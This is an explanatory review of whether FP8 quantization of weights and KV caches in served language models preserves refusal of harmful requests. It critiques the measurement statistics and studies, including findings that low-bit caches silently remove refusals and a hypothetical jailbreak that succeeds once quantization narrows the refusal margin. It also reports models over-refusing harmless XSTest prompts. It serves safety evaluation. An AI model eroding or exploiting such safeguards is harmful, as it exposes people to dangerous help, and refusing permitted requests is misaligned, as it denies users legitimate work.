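# Does FP8 serving preserve safety behaviour in language models of 7B to 70B parameters?

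## FP8 serving and how refusal is measured

FP8 serving means running a trained language model with some of its numbers held in 8-bit floating point instead of the usual 16 bits. It needs no retraining and halves the memory those numbers take up. It is an approximation, because 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. The practice is now common. According to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026), Meta reportedly used FP8 to run Llama 3, while Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 used it in training as well.

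Developers usually test FP8 models on text prediction, mathematics, coding or recall, but these tests don't measure refusals. Chat models are trained to refuse requests for help with, say, a weapon or a fraud, and a model could in principle lose some of these refusals while still doing well at mathematics. Researchers still disagree about whether FP8 causes such losses in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (7B to 70B), the range that matters most for production.

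### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's walkthrough of the open-source serving program vLLM, describes two phases in handling a request. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it runs once for each further token, with only the newest token as new input, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

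Attention connects the newest token to the tokens before it. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to get scores, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A token's key and value do not change once the model has computed them, so the server stores them in the KV cache to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token.

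vLLM keeps the cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default. When two requests open with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, the server can reuse the blocks from the first request for the second (prefix caching).

During decoding, the GPU has to load all the model's weights and the request's cache from memory to produce each token, so memory traffic limits speed more than arithmetic does. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues note in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that at contexts of 128,000 tokens and more, the cache often takes up most of the GPU's memory. Storing it in FP8 makes room for longer conversations or more simultaneous users. In their load test of Llama-3.1-8B, with eight requests at a time and about 20,000 input tokens each, the FP8 setting raised output by 14.9%.

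Rounding the cached keys and values could affect refusal because, once decoding begins, the prompt influences the rest of the answer only through them. If rounding distorts them, the model continues from a slightly altered version of the request. The distortion may well be too small to matter, but that has to be tested.

### Weights, activations and cache

FP8 can enter a served model in three places, and operators can choose them separately.

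| Place | What the numbers are | Setting in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameters that training fixed | An FP8 copy of the model, or `--quantization="fp8"` |
| Activations | Intermediate results, new for every token | The same settings, on GPUs that support FP8 arithmetic |
| KV cache | Keys and values of earlier tokens | `--kv-cache-dtype fp8` |

W8A8 means 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations. vLLM's *FP8 W8A8* reports that it halves model memory and gives up to 1.6 times the throughput. Older GPUs without FP8 arithmetic can still store the weights in 8 bits and compute with 16-bit activations. The cache flag does not quantize the weights or the inputs to the layers that use them, so Kübler and colleagues tested FP8 caches both on models with 16-bit weights and activations and on FP8 versions of the same models.

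vLLM's FP8 cache flag can change more than the cache. An older edition of vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* describes FP8 as a storage format, with no 8-bit attention arithmetic. According to the current edition, when the flag is on and the server uses FlashAttention 3, a fast attention routine, the server also rounds the queries to FP8 and computes attention in FP8. Two experiments on "an FP8 cache" may therefore have used different arithmetic, depending on the software version and the GPU, so a careful write-up records both.

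### What an 8-bit number can hold

A floating-point number is stored in base-two scientific notation. It has a sign, an exponent that sets a power of two, and a mantissa that gives the number's position between that power and the next. For example, thirteen is +1.101 × 2³ in binary. Ordinary numbers always start with 1 in this notation, so the computer stores only the digits after the point, here 101. More exponent bits give a wider range of magnitudes, and more mantissa bits give finer steps between consecutive powers of two.

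An 8-bit floating-point format uses one bit for the sign and divides the other seven between exponent and mantissa. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic et al., 2022), a joint proposal from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, defines two formats, E4M3 (four exponent bits and three mantissa bits) and E5M2 (five exponent bits and two mantissa bits).

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Distinct values from 8 up to 16 |
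|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1,024 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 4 |

E4M3 can represent 13 exactly. Between 8 and 14, E5M2 can represent only 8, 10, 12 and 14, so the usual rounding rule turns 13 into 12. But E5M2's largest finite value is more than 100 times that of E4M3.

Micikevicius and colleagues recommended E4M3 for weights and activations, and E5M2 for training gradients, which vary more in size. In 2023, an industry group that included AMD, Google and Meta wrote both formats into a common specification. The largest E4M3 value is 448, because the format's designers used the codes for infinity and most of the codes for invalid results to extend the range. Some software documentation gives the maximum as 240, which it would be under older floating-point conventions.

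Values can exceed the format's maximum of 448, so the software divides a set of them by one number, called a scale factor, before rounding and multiplies the result by it afterwards. If the largest key in a layer is 1,792, a scale factor of 4 brings it to exactly 448. NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache* describes the standard recipe for a cache, which is to run sample text through the model, record the largest absolute key and value in each layer, and divide each by 448 to get the scale factors.

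FP8 fits the data better when fewer numbers share a scale factor, but the extra scale factors take a little more storage. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) lists the common choices in training: one scale per tensor (a whole array of numbers), one per block, as in DeepSeek-V3, where a block of activations holds 128 values, or one per 32 consecutive values. For the cache, vLLM offers one scale per tensor or one per attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). *Quantized KV Cache*, a manual page for the competing open-source server SGLang, lists only one scale per tensor.

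*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) explains that a small fraction of channels (single coordinates of the key or value vectors) span far wider ranges than the rest. Sharing a scale factor matters because these outlier channels determine its value for every channel that shares it.

Many operators may never compute a scale factor. vLLM lets them leave every scale at 1.0, estimate the scales from random tokens at start-up, or calibrate them on a dataset, which its developers recommend. SGLang also defaults to 1.0 when the operator supplies no scales, with a warning about possible accuracy problems. Kübler and colleagues deliberately ran their accuracy tests with all scales at 1.0, which they regard as the worst case. Their tests therefore fairly represent a server whose operator set the flag and did nothing else, but they did not measure refusal.

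### Prompt sets for refusal

This gap is common in the literature. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) presents a new cache method and evaluates it on task accuracy and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The paper states that cache compression can remove refusals while barely changing perplexity, and that its evaluation does not test for this.

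Testing for it takes a fixed list of harmful requests. The tester sends each one to the model, labels the answer as refusal or compliance, and reports the share of refusals, the refusal rate. Four lists recur in the studies of serving optimisations:

- AdvBench, with 520 prompts as Xu and colleagues used it
- HarmBench, with 320 prompts in their study and 400 in Banterhearts' *Phase 6 Decision Whitepaper* (2026), the summary of an independent research project on model serving
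- JailbreakBench, with 100 prompts in the Banterhearts tests
- StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts in the same tests

The two HarmBench counts show that test sets with the same name may contain different prompts. Prompt difficulty also affects what a test can detect. If a model at 16 bits already refuses every prompt, the test can detect lost refusals but not gained ones. If the requests are so blatant that the model refuses each by a wide margin, the test may miss damage that would show on borderline requests.

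A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful prompts. *XSTest* (2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, many of which sound alarming because of a word with two meanings. It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, made with the smallest possible edits. For example, a question about how to "kill a Python process" (a running computer program) becomes one about how to kill a person. A model that can tell the two apart answers the first and declines the second. A new refusal therefore counts as an improvement on AdvBench but as an error on XSTest's safe prompts.

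### Judges

People rarely label the answers, because there are often thousands of them. The simplest automated method is a text rule that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Rules take little compute and give repeatable results, but they miss refusals in unusual wording and can count an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal. Most studies therefore use a second language model to label the answers, alone or alongside a rule.

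The usual check on a judge is Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Xu and colleagues used WildGuard, a 7B classifier, as the judge. It agreed with another classifier, Llama Guard 3, on 93.0% of answers, for a κ of 0.84. In a blinded audit, WildGuard's κ against the settled human labels was 0.86, close to the 0.89 between the human annotators.

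Banterhearts combined a text rule with two general-purpose models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement between the two models (κ) was 0.69 on a mixed set of tasks and 0.83 on the standard prompt sets, where refusals are clearer. The project uses a single judge only when κ is at least 0.70, and otherwise takes a majority vote of at least three judges.

It also found that specialised safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, agreed with the general-purpose judges less often than chance, with κ between −0.13 and −0.26. It attributes this to a difference in what they rate: the classifiers rate how harmful the prompt and answer are together, while the general-purpose judges rate whether the answer declines. This makes comparisons between studies risky, since a "flip" under one kind of judge may not be a flip under the other. It also makes WildGuard's agreement with Llama Guard 3 weaker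 evidence that WildGuard measures refusal than the human audit is.

### A worked example with 500 prompts

Suppose a tester sends the same 500 harmful prompts to a model at 16-bit precision and again at FP8. The model refuses 450 of them at 16 bits. At FP8, it complies with 20 of those 450 and refuses 20 of the 50 it had complied with at 16 bits.

| | Refuses at FP8 | Complies at FP8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
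| Refuses at 16 bits | 430 | 20 | 450 |
| Complies at 16 bits | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The refusal rate is 90% both times, so reporting only the rates would show no effect, even though the model now answers 20 harmful requests that it used to decline.

Xu and colleagues designed their main measure to detect this. The conditional flip rate is the share of the original refusals that turn into compliance, here 20 / 450, or 4.4%. The 95% interval, by the Wilson method they use, is about 2.9% to 6.8%. Because the measure leaves out the 20 refusals gained, it cannot distinguish a model that has become more compliant overall from one whose borderline decisions have changed in both directions.

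Banterhearts started instead from the discordant pairs, which are the prompts that get a refusal under one precision but not the other. The example has 40. The other 460 prompts had the same outcome under both precisions, so they carry no information about the direction of any change. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs to check whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. With b refusals lost and c gained, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). For 20 lost and 20 gained, it is zero and the test detects no change. If 30 had been lost and 10 gained, the refusal rate would have dropped from 90% to 86% and the statistic would be 10. A split that uneven would arise by chance about twice in a thousand.

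The same 500 answers can therefore be correctly reported as "4.4% of refusals lost" or as "no change in refusal". An operator who wants to know whether the model has become more permissive overall needs the net change. If particular requests must always be refused, 20 new refusals elsewhere do not make up for the lost ones.

Some discordant pairs would appear even if FP8 had no effect on refusals. Many servers pick each token partly at random, to a degree set by the temperature, so two 16-bit runs can disagree. Xu and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding), while Banterhearts tested three temperatures, including zero. Judging errors also create discordant pairs. If a judge mislabels 2% of answers at random, and the two runs word their answers differently without any real change in refusal, 500 prompts will still yield about 20 discordant pairs. A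 second 16-bit run, labelled by the same judge, shows how many discordant pairs occur without FP8.

### "No difference detected" and "shown equivalent"

A non-significant McNemar test does not prove that the refusal rate is unchanged, because the test may have had too few prompts to detect a change. If the example had only 100 prompts in the same proportions, there would be 90 refusals at 16 bits, with 4 lost and 4 gained. The test would again find no significant difference, but the 90% confidence interval for the change in the refusal rate would extend about 4.7 percentage points on either side of zero, so the data would be consistent with a real fall of 4 points.

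An equivalence test assumes there is a meaningful change unless the data rule it out. The tester first sets a margin within which a change would be too small to matter. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), then checks whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise larger than the margin. In practice, the 90% interval has to lie wholly inside the margin. Banterhearts used a margin of 3 points either way. The 100-prompt version fails at that margin. With 500 prompts, the interval shrinks to about 2.1 points either side of zero (the standard error is √40 / 500, or 1.3 points), and the test passes.

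A refusal null, a result in which the tester detected no change in refusal, is thus much stronger evidence when an equivalence test supports it. The test supports a claim only about the quantity tested. The 500-prompt example passes for the refusal rate even though the model no longer refuses 4.4% of the prompts it originally refused. The choice of margin is also a judgement, since 3 points on a list of 500 is 15 harmful requests, and not every operator would call that negligible.

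### Where the question comes from

The Banterhearts whitepaper, dated 28 May 2026, combines a series of technical reports and issues what it calls a certificate. Under this certificate, operators may enable an E4M3 cache for instruction-tuned models of 1B to 4B parameters without retesting each configuration, because the project found no loss of refusals of harmful requests at that size. The certificate covers three model families (Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3), one version of vLLM (0.19.1) and short contexts.

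Banterhearts explicitly excludes models of 7B to 72B. The project had planned a study at that scale, which depended on cloud hardware, but had not run it. It did set two criteria in advance for the standard prompt sets. The pooled odds ratio must be statistically compatible with 1, and at least 95% of the comparisons must pass the equivalence test at 3 points. The odds ratio compares discordant pairs in one direction with those in the other. Until someone meets both criteria, the project advises operators of larger models to run the prompt sets on their own configuration before they enable FP8.

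## The case that FP8 leaves refusal unchanged

The Banterhearts certificate rests on three studies of FP8 caches, all by one independent researcher. Kadadekar, in *Measurement-Validity Substrate and the Inference-Flag Safety Null Line*, combines them into an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. An FP8 cache leaves the model's weights at 16 bits. The habit of refusing comes from training and sits in the weights, so the cache can affect it only through small errors in attention.
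2. Served models already produce slightly different numbers under different loads, because a GPU may do its sums differently when it handles more requests at once. Identical numbers are therefore the wrong standard, and operators should ask whether behaviour stays the same.
3. When the same harmful prompts go to a model at both precisions, refusals do not measurably change.
4. This holds across batch sizes, prefix caching and temperatures, so operators can skip the retest for each configuration.

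The fourth step is the most useful in practice. Testing every combination of settings is expensive, and Kadadekar thinks most teams skip such tests altogether because of the cost. The savings from FP8 are also large. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that an E4M3 cache let the company hold 1.37 million tokens of context in memory for the Kimi K2.6 model, up from about 686,000.

The project's rules forbid the sentence "FP8 is safe" and allow only the weaker claim that tests under stated conditions detected no effect. The first step of the argument is also uncertain, because small shifts in attention could build up over many tokens until the model complies instead of refusing, as Kadadekar (2026) acknowledges in *Technical Report 145*. The case therefore depends on the experiments.

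### One flag, three small models

Kadadekar designed Report 145 to isolate the effect of the cache setting. The study collected 24,054 answers from Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the cache in either FP16 or E4M3 and the weights always in FP16. vLLM ran on a laptop GPU with greedy decoding and a fixed random seed, and answers were limited to 256 tokens. The published server options include no calibration step, so the scale factors were presumably all 1.0.

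In the main comparison, each model received 1,003 prompts at both precisions, 518 testing safety and 485 testing knowledge and reasoning. Automatic rules scored each safety answer as acceptable or not, and Gemma 3 12B labelled the same answers as a check.

| Model | Acceptable at 16 bits | Lost under FP8 | Gained under FP8 | p (McNemar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.3% | 17 | 16 | 1.00 |
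| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.9% | 18 | 14 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.7% | 45 | 35 | 0.31 |

None of the differences is significant. Pooled across the three models, the odds of an acceptable answer were 1.05 times as high at 16 bits as under FP8 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.23), where 1 would mean no change. The upper end of the interval corresponds to a fall of about 4 points from the 16-bit average of 73%, so a large loss is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

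Further experiments tested whether FP8 would have an effect under other conditions. Its effect was about the same whether the Llama models handled one, four or eight requests at a time. In 100 five-turn conversations, four harmless turns led up to a safety test. Llama-3.2-3B gave the same final outcome at both precisions every time, while Llama-3.2-1B went from acceptable to unacceptable under FP8 in five conversations and the other way in one (p = 0.22). With prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the gap between the two precisions did not grow steadily with length.

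With an E4M3 cache, Qwen2.5-1.5B did get worse on the knowledge and reasoning questions. It lost 70 correct answers and gained 37, a difference that remains significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.0018). Kadadekar takes this as support for the null result on safety, because damage specific to refusal should have lowered safety while knowledge held up, and the opposite happened. This is a fair argument against a mechanism specific to refusal, but the result is less reassuring about general damage, since it shows that the cache can noticeably change this model's answers.

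### The standard prompt sets

To check whether the null result came from an unusual choice of prompts, Kadadekar kept the same models, software and settings in Report 149 but used prompts from HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest. Kadadekar also switched the scoring to the project's panel of a text rule and two judge models. An answer counted as correct if the model refused a harmful prompt or answered one of XSTest's safe ones.

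The study produced 7,578 answers and 3,537 usable pairs. Only 27 pairs (0.76%) showed a change under FP8, 12 for the worse and 15 for the better. The paired odds ratio is 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 1.70, after adding 0.5 to each count so that the ratio stays finite if one is zero. All 12 combinations of model and prompt set passed the equivalence test with a margin of 3 points, and 11 passed with a margin of 1 point. The largest change was an improvement of 2.14 points, with Llama-3.2-1B answering more of XSTest's safe prompts under FP8.

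The "12 of 12" result is weaker than it sounds because six of the combinations had no changed pairs. All three models refused every JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT prompt at both precisions. Kadadekar calculates the interval for the equivalence test by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated samples from the observed differences. If every observed difference is zero, every sample is zero too, so the interval has no width and the test would pass even with ten prompts.

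The rule of three is a better guide for such cases. If a tester sees no losses in n independent prompts, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. This upper limit is about 3% for the 100 JailbreakBench prompts and 1% for the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Both fit the 3-point margin, though JailbreakBench only just does. Kadadekar accepts that HarmBench and XSTest are the informative half of the study.

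### Batch size, shared prefixes and temperature

Report 152 tests the fourth step of the argument. It adds Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-mini, bringing the total to five models from three families. The baseline configuration handles one request at a time, without prefix caching, at temperature zero. Kadadekar then changed one setting at a time: a batch of 8 or 32 requests, prefix caching on, or a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0. Each of the six configurations ran with a 16-bit cache and with an E4M3 cache. The planned runs with speculative decoding failed to start.

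The final dataset has 45,000 answers and 20,754 matched pairs. On the three harmful prompt sets, none of the 8,976 pairs changed.

This is the most striking number in the case for FP8, but it is based on fewer separate tests than it seems to be. An earlier pilot, *Technical Report 152*, reused up to 100 prompts from each set in every configuration, and the final totals fit the same plan for the harmful sets. If so, each model saw about 300 different harmful prompts, six times each. By the rule of three, zero losses in 300 prompts is consistent with a true loss rate of up to 1% for a given model, which is still a tight bound for prompts of this kind.

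All the changes came from XSTest. Kadadekar publishes odds ratios for them, and the counts below follow from those ratios, their intervals and the formula.

| Model family | Worse under FP8 | Better under FP8 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 79 | 20 | 3.88 |
| Llama 3.2 | 7 | 15 | 0.48 |
| Phi-3 | 1 | 11 | 0.13 |
| All | 87 | 46 | 1.88 |

Under FP8, the Qwen models became slightly more prone to over-refusal, which means refusing harmless prompts. This inconveniences users but doesn't make the models more dangerous. Kadadekar still recommends using FP8 with Qwen and monitoring over-refusal at temperatures above zero.

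The synthesis attributes 91% of the changes to the Qwen family, but that figure covers only changes for the worse. Qwen accounts for 74% of all changes. The synthesis also puts the Qwen effect below one percentage point. On XSTest, the net effect is 59 pairs out of at most 5,400, or at least 1.1 points. It falls below one point only when averaged with the harmful prompt sets, where nothing changed.

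Eleven of Phi-3's 12 changes were improvements, so the synthesis is also not quite right to describe that family as unaffected. FP8 seems to shift borderline decisions in different directions in different families. But one borderline prompt can appear in all six configurations, so these 133 changes may come from far fewer prompts, and the published intervals are probably too narrow.

To show that the serving settings don't matter, Kadadekar compares the largest and smallest effects of FP8 across the experiment. They differ by 2.99 points, just inside the 3-point margin. This is weaker than an equivalence test because it doesn't account for sampling error. But noise tends to push extremes apart, so the true spread may well be smaller. The design also can't show what happens when settings change together, as on a server that runs batches of 32 at temperature 1.0 with prefix caching, a combination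 the experiment didn't test.

### Larger models

All three studies cover models only up to about 4B parameters, and there is less direct evidence from larger models. In *Critical Weight Protection*, the FP8 results for Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ from the 16-bit results by less than 1 point, which is smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The technical report for the Beam model gives a refusal rate of 88.9% in BF16 and 89.7% in FP8.

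These results are what one would expect if FP8 did not change refusal. How strongly they support that conclusion depends partly on which numbers were in FP8. A server rounds the weights once but rounds new keys and values for every token, so detecting no change in refusal with FP8 weights would not show whether an FP8 cache changes it.

Report 145 also has a real case of losses and gains nearly cancelling out, as in the 500-prompt example. At 16 bits, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 69 of the report's 120 many-shot prompts, which place repeated unsafe examples before the request. Under FP8 it lost 15 of those refusals (22%) and gained 17 others, so the total only rose to 71. Similar losses and gains could also produce two nearly equal percentages like those for Beam.

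### Counting only the refusals

The main figures in Report 145 combine refusal with social bias and truthfulness. Of the 518 safety prompts, 270 test refusal (100 from AdvBench, 50 derived from JailbreakBench and the 120 many-shot prompts), 198 test social bias and 50 test truthfulness. Kadadekar publishes the changes for each group, so refusal can be examined separately.

| Model | Refusals at 16 bits (of 270) | Lost under FP8 | Gained under FP8 | Share of original refusals lost |
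|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 153 | 6 | 10 | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 182 | 10 | 6 | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 204 | 28 | 17 | 13.7% |

The net change is still not significant for any model (p is about 0.14 for Qwen), so the recount doesn't overturn the null result for the overall refusal rate. But in the recount the decision changed in 77 of 810 pairs, or nearly 10%, many more than the later studies found. Run-to-run noise probably explains little of this, because when Kadadekar compared the study's 16-bit scores with those from older runs, 34 of 36 matched exactly.

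Under FP8, Qwen lost six refusals on AdvBench and seven of 37 on the JailbreakBench prompts, and gained none on either. Kadadekar describes these counts as too small to be significant individually, but exact tests give p = 0.03 and p = 0.016. Neither result would survive correction for the 15 combinations of model and task. A combined split of 13 to 0 would occur by chance about once in 4,000 times. That figure overstates the evidence because it comes from grouping the prompts after seeing the results, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. On the same prompts, the two Llama models together lost 7 refusals and gained 13, so this is not a general effect of FP8.

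The scoring rule could be responsible for the measured differences. It might have missed refusals that FP8 had reworded, and Gemma's labels matched the rule's on only 79% of the JailbreakBench answers. However, Kadadekar mentions that informal checks with Gemma's labels gave slightly larger differences, which counts against this explanation.

Report 149 doesn't settle the matter either. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 standard JailbreakBench prompts at both precisions in that study, but all three models refused 100% there, compared with 52% to 74% in Report 145. A gap that large must come from the prompts, the scoring or both, so Report 149 isn't a direct replication of Report 145 on this point.

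In the synthesis, Kadadekar treats Qwen's weak result as an early sign of the over-refusal effect in Report 152, but that doesn't fit the data. Report 145 contained no XSTest prompts, and Qwen's clearest safety losses came from complying with harmful requests it had refused at 16 bits, which is the opposite of over-refusal.

In Report 145's equivalence tests, both Llama models passed on safety overall, with falls of 0.4 and 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B was again the exception, narrowly failing with a fall of 3.09 points and an interval from 0.27 to 5.91. Across the study, only nine of 22 tests passed at a margin of 3 points. Many of the failures probably reflect small samples, since 17 tests passed at a margin of 5 points.

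Kadadekar argues that the study was large enough to detect any loss that matters. This is reasonable for the Llama models but not for Qwen. Qwen had 80 changed pairs among 518 prompts, which gives a standard error of √80 / 518, or 1.7 points. At that level, McNemar's test would miss a true 3-point fall more often than detect it.

### What 100% refusal can hide

*Technical Report 152* found no change in refusal, but its prompts may have been too easy to reveal a small one. In the pilot, every model refused every harmful prompt at both precisions. Refusals could still have fallen under FP8, so the report's conclusion that there was "no headroom" for FP8 to weaken refusal is not quite right. A large loss would have been obvious. Xu and colleagues, for example, found that an E5M2 cache removed 30.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals.

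A simple model of refusal shows why smaller damage is harder to see. A language model scores every candidate token before picking one. Let m be the score of the best token that opens a refusal, minus the score of the best token that opens a compliant answer. With greedy decoding, the language model starts to refuse whenever m is above zero.

Suppose a blatant request has a margin of m = 8 and FP8 lowers m by 2. The model still refuses, so the test shows no change. Now suppose a user adds a jailbreak, text designed to defeat refusal, that lowers m by 7. The jailbreak fails at 16 bits, where m becomes 8 − 7 = 1, but succeeds under FP8, where m becomes 6 − 7 = −1. These numbers are invented, and real refusals don't depend only on the first token. But if every prompt in a test starts with a wide margin, the test can't distinguish an FP8 cache that has no effect from one that removes part of that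 margin.

Kadadekar's results are consistent with this. The three prompt sets in Report 152 that produced no changes were the blatantly harmful ones. About 1% of pairs changed on XSTest, which includes many borderline requests. In Report 145, where the models refused 52% to 98% of harmful prompts depending on the group, nearly 10% changed. The prompts and scoring differ between the studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

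In Report 149, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the full HarmBench set changed slightly under FP8. In Report 152, with the same baseline settings, the same model's score on a smaller HarmBench sample did not change under FP8. The lack of change in Report 152 may be partly due to which prompts were sampled.

A reasonable reply to the ceiling objection is that operators care about answers, and a narrower margin does no harm if it never changes one. Among these studies, the many-shot prompts in Report 145 come closest to testing refusal under attack. On those prompts, FP8 removed 24 refusals and added 20 across the three models, so the net effect was close to zero. However, the prompts cover only one kind of attack, and the sample is fairly small.

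In a separate study, Kadadekar tried something similar to measuring the margin inside the model. The study covered 17 model versions, 11 of them with 4-bit weights, and used four kinds of internal measurement, including uncertainty about the first token and the direction in the model's activations that other researchers have linked to refusal. None reliably identified the versions that an earlier behavioural screen had flagged as dangerous. The strength of the refusal direction correlated with risk, but it was the same for different 4-bit versions of a given model, so it couldn't show which version was worse.

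Those tests used 4-bit weights, and an FP8 cache might behave differently. For now, though, harder prompts seem more reliable than internal measurements for detecting a shrinking margin.

### How far the studies check one another

Kadadekar describes the work as independent research in *Edge LLM Inference Under Real-World Constraints*, and all three reports are self-published. They document their methods in unusual detail, including the software versions, commands and detailed counts needed for the recounts above.

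The reports also describe their own mistakes. The first analysis in Report 149 gave an odds ratio of 3,411.5 because it applied a formula for unpaired data to paired data. The corrected value is 0.81, and the study's conclusion did not change. A more serious error occurred in the work on judges, where a faulty script used only about 100 of 13,724 answers, which led to the wrong conclusion that a single judge was enough. Kadadekar caught both errors by noticing that the results were implausible.

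This is good practice, but it tends to catch results that look wrong. It is less likely to catch a plausible misreading, such as the link between Qwen's lost refusals and its later over-refusal. Outside reviewers might have questioned that link.

Agreement between the three studies is also weaker evidence than agreement between studies by three separate teams, because they share an author, a version of vLLM and several models, and the last two share their judges. A problem with any of these could affect more than one study. Kadadekar accepts that only independent replication could show that the FP8 result carries over to other settings.

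Another limit is that all the FP8 cache tests ran on NVIDIA's Ada generation of GPUs, on either a laptop card or a workstation card. Kübler and colleagues describe a problem on Hopper, a generation of data-centre GPUs, where FP8 sums of 100,000 terms or more lose precision. vLLM now adds the numbers in two stages to limit the error. Kadadekar tested only 2,048 tokens, far below the length at which the problem appears. An operator who applies these results to a 70B model with long conversations on Hopper GPUs is therefore extrapolating across hardware and context length as well as model size.

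## The case that low-precision caches remove refusals

Kadadekar's studies stopped at about 4B parameters. Xu and colleagues tested eleven models from 3.8B to 72B, and their results were more worrying. They found that rounding the KV cache can remove refusals while the measures most operators watch stay normal.

The argument builds on earlier research suggesting that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activations. Perplexity depends on the other directions as well, so rounding error could distort the few that matter for refusal while barely changing perplexity.

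The study came out in June 2026, and the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists two other versions. In one, Xu and colleagues call cache quantization a "production default" in vLLM. This is an overstatement, because vLLM keeps the cache at 16 bits unless the operator changes the setting. The other, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, is mainly about where models encode refusal. Both versions draw on the same experiments, so they add no independent evidence.

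### Simulating a smaller cache

Most of the study's 1,894 prompts come from AdvBench, HarmBench and XSTest. The team wrote another 63, a mix of harmful requests, requests for private information and jailbreaks. The remaining 541 come from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. For the safety tests, the models ran with greedy decoding, a limit of 256 tokens and no system prompt (an operator's standing instructions). WildGuard labelled the answers. The weights stayed at 16 bits throughout.

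Most of the experiments simulated a low-precision cache. The test software rounded each key and value to an integer of a chosen width, then converted it back to 16 bits for the attention step. This reproduces the rounding error but saves no memory.

For the main results, the software found the smallest and largest numbers in each token's key or value vector and divided the range between them into 2ᵇ − 1 equal steps, where b is the number of bits. If the numbers run from −30 to 30, the step is 60 / 255, or about 0.235, at 8 bits and 60 / 15, or 4, at 4 bits. A value of 1 is rounded to 0.94 at 8 bits and to 0 at 4 bits.

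FP8's steps grow with the size of the number instead. With a scale factor of 1.0, E4M3 has steps of 0.125 just above 1 and steps of 2 just below 30, so it would store the 1 exactly. Results for 4-bit or 8-bit integers therefore don't carry over directly to FP8.

### What happened at 7B to 9B

The table gives the conditional flip rate on AdvBench for the six models with 7B to 9B parameters. The last column gives perplexity on encyclopaedia text at 16 bits and then at 4 bits.

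| Model | Refusal rate at 16 bits | Flips at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.52 → 44,985 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.22 → 5.37 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 5.30 → 5.45 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 6.86 → 7.50 |
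| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 6.43 → 7.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.73 → 7.85 |

Models of similar size start to lose refusals at very different bit widths. Llama and Gemma keep almost all their AdvBench refusals down to 3 bits and lose most of them at 2. Qwen starts to fail at a higher bit width than the table shows. Xu and colleagues report 6-bit refusals only for their own 63 prompts. On those prompts, Qwen lost 3 of its 48 original refusals at 8 bits and 17 at 6 bits.

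Perplexity is a poor predictor of lost refusals. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral's perplexity rises by only 3%, yet the model complies with 15.2% of the requests it used to refuse. With a 3-bit cache, Llama's perplexity reaches 31, nearly five times its normal value, but the model loses only 1.7% of its refusals.

The Mistral figure is the study's main example of silent damage. Mistral refused 328 of the 520 prompts at 16 bits and complied with 50 of those at 4 bits. But its total refusals fell only from 328 (63.1%) to 322 (61.9%), so it must also have refused 44 prompts at 4 bits that it had not refused at 16. A split of 50 to 44 is consistent with chance (p is about 0.6 by McNemar's test). At 3 bits, the refusal rate was 63.5%, slightly higher than at 16 bits.

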